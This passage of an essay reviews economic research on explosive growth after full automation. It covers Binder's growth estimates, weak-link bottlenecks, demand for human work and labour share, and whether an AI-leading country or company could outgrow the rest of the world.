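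A factory produces nothing until it is finished, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses by waiting. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder's table assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures took two years to become useful and nothing else changed, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.48, and output would still double in under 18 months.

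### The first years, and possible acceleration

No economy could grow this fast on the first day of full automation. The United States makes plenty of restaurant meals but few machine tools, and it needs machine tools to make more of them. Binder models the transition using 71 broader industries. In this model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods couldn't expand any faster.

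At first, physical goods would become more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might hire more people for a while. The model assumes that robots and AI systems capable of every job are available from the start, so any years spent developing them would add to its timeline.

Later parts of the series drop the assumption that firms keep their 2017 methods. Factories without staff don't need offices or payroll departments. Machines don't need to last thirty years, because in an economy that doubles every year, machines that old make up a negligible share of the stock. Cheap robots also make some methods from 1947 attractive again, because those methods used more labour and less machinery. Together these changes raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, although several of them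 depend on rough guesses.

The fourth part estimates that a solar power system could copy itself in between about ten days and a month if engineers designed its parts to last only a year. This is a maximum speed for energy production alone, and it relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use much simpler arithmetic to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. The value US manufacturers add each year is about half the value of their factories and equipment, so they could duplicate that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one. The second estimate starts with a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The need to build new robot factories raises the doubling time to one or two years,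 and saving on human designers and managers brings it back to about one.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was one of two people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. They also call their work a rough research note, and once give a looser estimate of "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of making a robot halved, which would double the growth rate. If that took three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this continued forever, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so physical limits would have to slow growth eventually. For a sense of those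 limits, Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast animal populations can grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell gives a reason to expect slower acceleration. Adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up improvements, but even an unlimited number can improve the line only so much in five minutes. He thinks AI systems might coordinate better than human brains can, though, which could raise the limit.

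### Who would want so much output

A household can use only so many cars. If people don't want an economy's output, it is hard to see why the economy would keep doubling. People also want to consume some output now, which leaves less to reinvest. Economists usually model that choice with a rule named after Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the growth rate with full reinvestment, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. η is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises 1%.

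With r at 0.79, η at 2 and a negligible ρ, output grows at a rate of 0.395 a year and doubles in about 1.8 years, while people consume half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer for η was 1.35, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.2 years. The last row of his table fits an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10%.

These results depend on people reinvesting far more than they do now. With r still at 0.79, an economy that reinvested only 5% of its net output would grow about 4% a year.

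The Ramsey rule also assumes that more consumption is always worth having. An example in Trammell's interview with Epoch AI casts doubt on this. In an economy where the only good is horses, ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would make someone as well off as a middle-class American today. Binder's assumption of fixed technology gives a conservative estimate of production but overstates demand, because growth without new inventions means more copies of existing goods, and people would eventually have enough of those.

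Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or about seven years if output doubles every 26 months. Growth beyond that level would need either new goods or a motive other than consumption.

Binder expects competition to motivate growth, with countries and companies reinvesting most of their output to keep up with one another. An arms race can absorb output without any obvious limit, so output could keep doubling long after consumers stopped wanting more. But the economy would then serve the rivalries of whoever controlled it more than the wants of most people.

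### Whether GDP would mean anything

The horse example also undermines real GDP as a measure of output. Any standard measure of real output doubles when the quantity of every good doubles, so with enough horses, the horse economy would have a higher real GDP than the United States, even though its people would be worse off. Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity", because no single number can measure both an increase in old goods and the arrival of new ones.

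GDP can also understate growth. Researchers quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* observe that AI revenue grows only moderately because the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. If AI output rose tenfold while its price fell 85%, revenue would rise by only 50%.

Binder avoids the problem by measuring physical output, which he considers a better guide to military power, employment and material abundance. This works well on the maximum-growth path, where every industry grows at the same rate, so measuring tonnes of steel or kilowatt-hours gives the same growth rate. During the transition the rates would differ, because machinery output could double in months while electricity output takes years. Physical output also doesn't measure how much people benefit, so doubling it need not double living standards.

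### Why other forecasts are so much lower

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 capabilities. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulates 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and the economy can produce more agents.

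| Estimate | What AI can do | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Some tasks, at 2023 capabilities | Adds 0.10–0.16 points a year |
| Sytsma, assistive AI | Help people but not replace them | Adds about 0.2 points a year |
| Sytsma, autonomous AI | Replace any worker | Adds about 4 points a year |
| Binder, with delays and consumption | Replace every worker, after the transition | Total growth of about 38% a year |

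In Sytsma's model, the gain is about twenty times larger when AI can replace people. By 2045, the economy with autonomous AI is on average 3.6 times as large as the one without it. The median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, which over twenty years would make the economy only about two-thirds larger, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth must pull the average up. In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth gap reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045.

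According to Binder, economists who predict slow growth implicitly predict that full automation won't happen. That seems a fair reply to Acemoglu, but in Sytsma's simulations agents can replace anyone and growth still averages only 4–6% a year. Agents that can replace people don't raise growth much if there are too few of them. The size of the gain in the simulations depends most on how many agents a unit of compute supports and how much the economy invests in compute. The averages also include the early years, when agents are scarce, whereas Binder's rate applies after the transition. The assumption of full automation therefore explains why growth estimates rise from tenths of a point to several points, while much of the remaining gap with Binder's rate comes from cheap compute, heavy reinvestment and timing.

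Growth also depends on which work machines take over. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research without automating production may not transform growth at all. An AI industry that wrote all its own software but still relied on people to build power plants might fall short of doubling every year.

Small gains so far are still poor evidence that later gains will be small. Acemoglu's estimate drew on ratings of which tasks language models could do. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell repeats an example from Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote the paper behind those ratings. She had to email him an explanation and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could have written the email, but she would then have had to study it before the call, so she would have saved no time. If much work is like this, automation produces little until AI can do both tasks, and then the gains arrive suddenly.

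### The disputes over energy and chips

The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder's calculation assumes full automation. Some critics doubt that such an explosion is even possible.

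The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times today's GDP, which is only about five doublings. Binder agrees about oil, but differs on how easily solar panels, nuclear plants and more common metals could replace scarce resources. The essay also notes that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% growth. This is weaker evidence, because those countries, unlike a fully automated economy, cannot manufacture workers.

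Chips are harder to judge. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so even expensive chips would barely slow growth. Time is a greater worry than cost, because advanced chips come from extremely complex plants with long lead times, and more money may not be enough to double their output every year. Binder's capital figures are too broad to resolve this question, since they cover only about 70 industries and combine chip plants with the rest of electronics. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one slow-improving type of capital could hold back all the others. Firms could use older kinds of chip that are easier to mass-produce, but they would need more of them and more electricity to run them, and electricity is already among the slowest industries to expand.

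## Human work that could stay essential or preferred

Binder's forecast depends on machines doing every job, but many growth economists expect some necessary jobs to stay with people for a long time. They argue that even a few such jobs would hold back the whole economy and take a growing share of its income.

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians as it ever did, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. When factories become more productive they can pay more, so orchestras, schools and hospitals must also raise pay to keep their staff. Their services then become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people still want those services, they spend a growing share of their income on them.

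In a review of Davidson's 2021 report, Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, used corn to illustrate the view that growth depends mostly on the things an economy is still bad at. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But because food became so cheap, farming has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent. Similarly, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, while US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

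### When 90% of tasks become free

A task is what Charles Jones calls a weak link when doing more of other tasks can't easily make up for it, so σ here measures how easily tasks substitute for one another.

The table describes a hypothetical economy that starts with 100 workers, no machines and an output of 100. Machines then take over the tasks of 90 workers, while the other ten keep doing work that no machine can do. The production function is the same kind as before, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

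| Amount of the automated tasks | Output if σ = 0.5 | Ten workers' share of income | Output if σ = 2 | Ten workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 10× | 526 | 53% | 868 | 3% |
| 100× | 917 | 92% | 8,281 | 1% |
| Free and unlimited | 1,000 | 100% | No limit | Approaches 0% |

If the tasks are complements, output can't exceed ten times its original level, even when nine-tenths of the work costs nothing. The ten of 100 workers still needed eventually receive all the income, so each earns a hundred times as much as before. The other 90 earn nothing unless they learn the remaining jobs. If they all do, everyone earns that hundredfold wage and the limit on output rises to a hundred times the original level.

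If the tasks are substitutes, the ten workers' share shrinks, but their total pay still rises, from 10 to about 91 in the hundredfold row.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the complements case. If tasks that account for a share s of income become free, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3, which lowers the ceiling in the example from 1,000 to 268. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. They assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP, and with σ at 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth.

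Jones and Tonetti base their value for σ partly on the studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Those studies give an upper limit for σ between tasks, because part of the substitution they measure is firms handing tasks over to machines. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. If computers could easily substitute for everything else, their share should have risen.

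AI may be changing this. In a June 2026 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. That would make sense if AI keeps creating new uses for computing. But one chip's price over three years is weak evidence against a 25-year trend.

The table also shows that a high labour share would not mean people still did most of the production. In the hundredfold row with σ at 0.5, the ten workers receive 92% of income, although they do the same amount of work as before and the machines do a hundred times as much. This is because income shares reflect what work sells for, and an extra unit of machine work has become almost worthless. An economy could therefore look human-centred in its national accounts even if machines made nearly all its physical goods.

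### How long the weak links could last

Jones and Tonetti think some jobs are likely to stay human for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. In their simulation where 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes.

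Those two futures look the same for about 75 years if machines keep improving at the pace they have across US private business. Growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. So economists could not tell from rising growth whether people would stay essential.

In one simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. This is an extreme case because the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

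The historical part of the paper supports the weak-link view but rests on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, however much the existing machines improved. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. From its answers, they estimate in the March 2026 draft that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, compared with five points in another draft. If automation proceeded at only half the pace that ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points. The arithmetic of weak links would still hold, but the historical data would be much weaker evidence of how fast they disappear.

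Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Much of the disagreement concerns timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible, it is hard to describe a path to it that avoids explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a new model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These positions are all compatible with the table above, which shows only what happens while some tasks remain human.

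Some bottlenecks would slow growth in a machine economy whether or not it employed people, so they wouldn't create jobs. Benjamin Jones points out that self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get passengers across town any faster and may cause traffic jams. An AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for one to be built. These bottlenecks are good reasons to expect slower growth than Binder does.

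Davidson replied that incomes could rise enormously without faster travel. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times world output per person. Raising everyone to that level within 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. But part of what the rich buy is other people's time. Robots could drive and cook for everyone, but if customers want a human cook, there aren't enough people to provide everyone with one.

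People could also become weak links that firms have reason to replace. In the Patel interview, Trammell describes a job in which machines do nine-tenths of the work faster and more reliably than any person. A human doing the last tenth could make the whole product slower to produce or lower in quality, so the firm might prefer a machine for that part too, even if a person were cheaper.

### Wanting a person to do it

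Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects human involvement itself to be scarce. In the same interview, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that buyers value more because a person took part. Such work can stay human even if a machine could do it well, unlike a weak link.

Imas's relational sector could include doctors, and isn't made up mainly of performers such as ballerinas. Machines could take over the insurance forms and calls to drug companies that fill much of a doctor's day. If patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person who can comfort them, the job would belong to the relational sector even if every other task were automated. The same reasoning applies to nursing, teaching and therapy.

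Imas and his colleagues tested this taste by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print dropped sharply, while bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas interprets the drop as a loss of connection with the artist.

Buyers may instead have wanted something few others could have. Such status goods could support some human work in a very rich economy, because nobody can mass-produce an original. But land on a famous street is also scarce, and the money spent on it goes to its owner, so rich people competing for status might enrich landowners more than artists.

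Religious roles may be more secure than artistic ones. If a congregation believes that only an ordained person can perform a rite, a machine can't substitute for that person, even if it preaches better. But demand for ceremonies such as weddings and funerals is limited, so the work could stay human without becoming a large part of the economy.

Clients pay lawyers partly so that somebody is accountable for the advice. Licensing rules also reserve some legal work for humans, which protects jobs even when clients would be happy with a machine. Davidson warns that this protection may be limited, since AI could do most of the work and a qualified person could merely sign it off. Trammell thinks that such restrictions, including the requirement for human judges, jurors and legislators, will be temporary because societies with more efficient AI-run institutions will tend to outcompete the rest.

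Tastes may also change. People who grow up with AI therapists may stop caring whether a human is listening. Imas suggests that natural selection could push the other way, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, selection would take many generations, while the transitions economists are modelling take years or decades.

Nobody knows how large this demand is. Imas says economists lack data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service, and how that amount would change as the machine version got cheaper.

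### Who does the spending

Strong demand for human work could keep many people in jobs, but whether it would also maintain labour's share of income depends on what else people can buy.

Trammell accepts that people could end up spending most of their money on one another's services, but he doesn't expect it. This would happen if people quickly got enough of everything machines make, because the price of machine-made goods would then fall faster than their quantity rose. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who foresaw automation but not new products. She might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

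History also supports Imas. As machines made goods cheaper over the past two centuries, people spent the savings on services, and employment stayed high. But for most services, customers couldn't choose a machine instead, so their spending doesn't show how much they wanted a person and how much they just wanted the service, such as a haircut.

Consumers are also only some of the buyers. Today, investment supports jobs because people build the factories and install the equipment. In a fully automated economy, as Patel points out, machines could do all of that. Human work would then earn money only when someone bought it to consume, so

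labour share = share of output consumed × share of consumption spent on human work

| Share of output reinvested | Labour share if 10% of consumption goes to human work | If 50% does | If 90% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 9% |

At today's US saving rate (roughly the first row), people would have to spend three-quarters of their consumption on human work to keep the labour share near 60%. If they reinvested half of output, the labour share could not exceed 50% even if they spent all their consumption on human work.

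Falling prices could soften this result. Trammell notes that if one robot can make a hundred more within a year, robots may become so cheap that even vast numbers of them make up little of total spending. Investment would then stay modest in money terms, and the labour share could stay high. Imas adds that once people have enough machine-made goods, the return on capital should fall, which would encourage the rich to spend more and invest less.

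Whether a preference for human services can sustain labour's share of income depends on the rich getting tired of accumulating. Trammell compares two people who start out equally wealthy. One soon has enough of what machines can provide and spends freely on human services. The other wants to explore the universe, so she always has a use for more machines and saves more. In the long run she owns most of the wealth, and labour's share of the economy approaches its share of her spending, which is close to zero. Imas replies that people usually accumulate wealth for admiration or comfort, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell answers that some people's wish to accumulate is open-ended, and that until now their fortunes have tended to disperse because they died and left the money to spendthrift heirs or charitable foundations.

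AI systems might also become buyers. Imas sees no reason why an autonomous AI with wants of its own would prefer to deal with people. If such systems accounted for half of all consumption and bought no human work, every figure in the table would halve. A preference for dealing with people can therefore protect the labour share only if the people who have it control most of the spending.

### How much today's economy depends on people

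In the official data that Jones and Tonetti use, labour's share of income in US private business was still 58% in 2023, down from 65% in 1950 and 67% in 2000. Imas doubts that the fall is real, because statisticians have changed how they count income, and he cites work that finds no decline under consistent accounting. He also says that the employment rate among Americans of prime working age is higher than at any time except its peak in 2000.

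Neither figure is much use as an early warning of full automation. As the first table showed, workers' share of income can rise while machines take over more tasks, then disappear if they take over the last ones. A falling share doesn't prove automation either, because higher house prices or profit margins can also lower it.

Trammell prefers to measure capital's share across the whole supply chain. Suppose a phone sells for $100. The final factory pays $10 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $60 on parts. At that factory alone, capital earns three-quarters of the value added. But if the firms that make the parts pay $40 of their $60 in wages, workers receive half the price of the phone. Trammell calls the share of the full price that goes to owners the network-adjusted capital share. He says that for US computers and electronics it has been very stable, at around 50%.

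If the share reached 100% for robots, chips and everything needed to make them, machines could reproduce without human work. At 50%, they are nowhere near doing so. But the share is a poor guide to how soon they will. It could reach 99% while one job remained that nobody knew how to automate, or stay at 50% after machines had learned every job if people remained cheaper. Higher profits can also raise the share without any new automation.

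Software offers a more direct test, because AI has advanced further there than in most other work and the stages of production leave public records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

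The weak-link argument predicts these losses between stages if people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple production model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, well within the range for complements.

Even the extra releases have found few users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together collected roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover and use them. If customers' attention is the limit, hiring more developers would not ease it.

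The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that its numbers may not apply to other industries. It also doesn't show that the human stages are permanent. The model fitted to autocomplete underestimates how much the newer agents increase merge requests, in which developers submit finished changes for review. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the agents have begun to do some of the later work. The elasticity of 0.25 describes how much human effort one generation of tools needed, and the newer agents already seem to need less.

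## Whether the faster-growing economy comes to outweigh the others

If machines take over the remaining human work in one economy, it may grow much faster than its neighbours. How soon it outweighs them depends on its starting size and on the gap in growth rates. With constant rates, the ratio between the two economies follows

F/S = (F₀/S₀) × e^((f − s)t)

where F and S are the outputs of the fast and slow economies, F₀ and S₀ are their starting values, and f and s are their continuous growth rates. In the table, an AI-driven economy starts with 5% of combined output, and its human-centred neighbour grows 2% a year.

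| Growth of the AI-driven economy | Years until it has half of output | Years until it has 95% | Combined output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 196 | 960× |
| 10% | 37 | 74 | 83× |
| 30% | 11 | 21 | 29× |

The human-centred economy never shrinks. In the 10% row, it more than quadruples while its share falls from 95% to 5%.

The last column is a reason for caution because, by Binder's estimates, copper would already be hard to mine in an economy ten times today's size. At 10% or 30% growth, the AI-driven economy could reach half of total output before that point, but reaching 95% would require far more output than his estimates cover.

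The table also assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts. A one-time gain changes shares only once. If the small economy doubled its output and then went back to growing 2% a year, its share would rise from 5% to 9.5% and stay there. To reach half, it would need a nineteenfold gain. Jones and Tonetti expect that making all remote work free would raise output by less than a fifth, which would take the small economy's share to just under 6%.

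Shares also depend on prices. As the AI-driven economy produces more machine-made goods, it will probably have to sell them more cheaply. If their price fell 4% a year relative to the human-centred economy's prices, the eight-point gap in the 10% row would shrink to four points in money terms, and the AI-driven economy would need 74 years to reach half of the total. It would still make most of the physical goods long before that.

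### When size itself speeds up growth

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a case where the gap widens by itself. He calls the essay speculative and sets military action aside. His question is whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of world output just by growing. He assumes that AI has restarted the feedback loop that once made growth superexponential, and represents each country's output as

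Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Here is what happens to two countries that start with outputs of 60 and 40, with k set at 0.001:

| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Its growth rate | Larger country's share |
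|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 600% | 118 | 12% | 98% |

A few weeks later the formula gives infinite output, so something must stop the acceleration before then. If growth in both countries levelled off at 10% a year, the larger country's share would settle at about 70%. If it levelled off at one doubling every two years, the share would be about 95%. This fits Davidson's remark that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority. He thinks it is plausible that output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

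In the formula, each country uses only its own inputs and ideas. If the two countries in the table pooled everything, they would form one economy of size 100, both would initially grow 10% a year, and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. Even the larger country would at first grow faster than it would alone.

Trade therefore makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, because a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

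Even a country with more than half of world output couldn't make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Americans would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before they could do without it. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate better terms.

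This reply depends on the losses being equal. If the leader had 60% of world output and only its own output fell to a third, its share would drop to 33%, and the other countries could outgrow it. A country that leads in AI but depends on foreign chip-making machines might well lose more than its suppliers, at least at first.

### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that the leader has to invent new technology, while everyone else can copy it. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a graph of how performance rose with computing time was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Other countries can also train their own models on the output of an AI system they rent, and take apart any robot they buy.

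The leading country's own companies would have strong reasons to help other economies grow. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany use instructions from American AI systems to build robots in existing factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

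To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make Americans richer, which would take a large and well-coordinated effort. Davidson can imagine a small faction making that effort if it had seized power and wanted world dominance. He thinks it more likely that a coalition of the United States and its allies would do so, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A coalition led by China could do the same. Without such an effort, he expects a lot of diffusion, but he is unsure whether that would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

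How much copying helps depends on how long it takes. Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, but D years later, and the leader grows at a steady rate g. The follower's output is then e^(−gD) times the leader's:

| Delay | Leader grows 2% a year | Leader grows 10% a year | Leader grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 years | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 20 years | 67% | 14% | 0.2% |

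If the follower copies the leader after a fixed delay, it falls behind while the leader's growth accelerates, then grows just as fast from a lower level. Copying would therefore stop the leader's share from approaching 100%. But a ten-year delay, which hardly matters at today's growth rates, would leave the follower very far behind at 30% growth.

AI might shorten the delay before followers copy a new product, since AI that can invent a product in a week can probably also work out how a rival made one. But followers would need comparably good AI. Human engineers would take about as long as ever to copy a new robot, and it could be obsolete by the time they finished.

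Diffusion also protects countries more than it protects human-centred economies. In Davidson's example, Germany keeps up by letting AI systems run its factories. A country that refused to do so would gain little from copying the technology, and if the technology spread quickly, that country would soon have many fast-growing neighbours instead of one.

### Coalitions that split, and companies that grow alone

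If a bare majority can outgrow everyone else, a smaller majority within it can then outgrow the rest of the group. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no one start the process.

He doubts this fear would deter a coalition. Its members might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group could use to exclude the rest. They might also use AI to make binding promises not to split, or simply accept the risk. The problem doesn't arise for a single country, whose government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

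A company could find it easier than a country to refuse deals that help its rivals. Davidson describes an AI company that briefly has a monopoly on the best systems and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months, perhaps before competitors caught up. If it doubled every year, matching the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and governments would have plenty of time to intervene. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AGI, but later said it was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously by then. He still considers the scenario unlikely.

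### The evidence on catch-up growth

The historical evidence on whether poor countries catch up with rich ones is mixed. Studies in the 1990s found little sign of it. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, added 25 years of data and found that poor countries had been catching up since 2000. The Economist's *How covid-19 could impede the catch-up of poor countries with rich ones* (2021) reports their finding that incomes per person in the emerging world fell behind by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, and caught up by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Even at the later rate, halving the gap would take about a century.

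Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also found that poor countries had been slowly catching up with rich ones since the mid-1990s. They reversed their view in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026) because poor countries had begun falling behind again. Part of the earlier progress may have come from China's temporary demand for raw materials. Imam and Temple (2025), in *Growth, Interrupted*, attribute part of it to fewer and shorter crises. Nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019, according to the World Bank's June 2026 forecast, as quoted in The Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a lost decade* (2026).

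Since 1990, income per person has grown 0.8% a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and more than 6% a year in East Asia, according to *Are the Poorest Catching Up?* by Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros. Over thirty years, 0.8% annual growth raises income by about a quarter, while 6% growth multiplies it nearly sixfold.

Even where countries have caught up, the cause may not have been better technology. Verma (2024) finds that outside Sub-Saharan Africa, all of the convergence between 1980 and 2019 came from physical capital and education, while the productivity gap widened. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) estimate that countries take an average of 16 years to leave the bottom group for capital, 32 for education and skills, and 44 for productivity. Countries with below-median education and skills take an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity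 group, compared with 28 for the rest, though Imam and Temple don't claim that schooling causes the difference.

Tractors in Sub-Saharan Africa are one example of why productivity is so slow to catch up. Countries could import them, but many tractors stood idle because farmers lacked credit, fuel or anyone to repair them. AI systems could face the same problem if they mostly help skilled people and well-run firms. But they could also ease it by supplying missing expertise, such as how to repair a tractor.

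Forecasters disagree about which effect will be larger. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The World Bank is more hopeful. It suggests that developing countries could achieve a century of development in a decade if they quickly improve their power supply, internet access and skills, but it also warns that AI could widen the gap (reported in Daily Sabah, *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*).

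### When cheap labour loses its value

Catch-up growth could also end because machines take over the work that made it possible. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, point out that the only enormously successful development strategy of the past fifty years was to use cheap labour to make simple goods for export, as countries such as South Korea did. The factories brought in foreign currency, tax revenue and knowledge, which helped these countries move on to more complex products. If robots can make the simple goods more cheaply, other poor countries can't start that way.

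In their model, a developing country owns only labour, and the world combines labour with capital to produce

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.3 to 0.5. World output goes up 15%, but the developing country's income falls 18%. If it has half the world's workers, its share of world income drops from 35% to 25%. The country is poorer even though it works as hard as before and has no less technology.

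This is a short-run result. In the long run, higher returns lead investors to build more capital, which raises wages again if labour is the only scarce input. If land or minerals are scarce too, their owners may take the gains, and workers can stay worse off.

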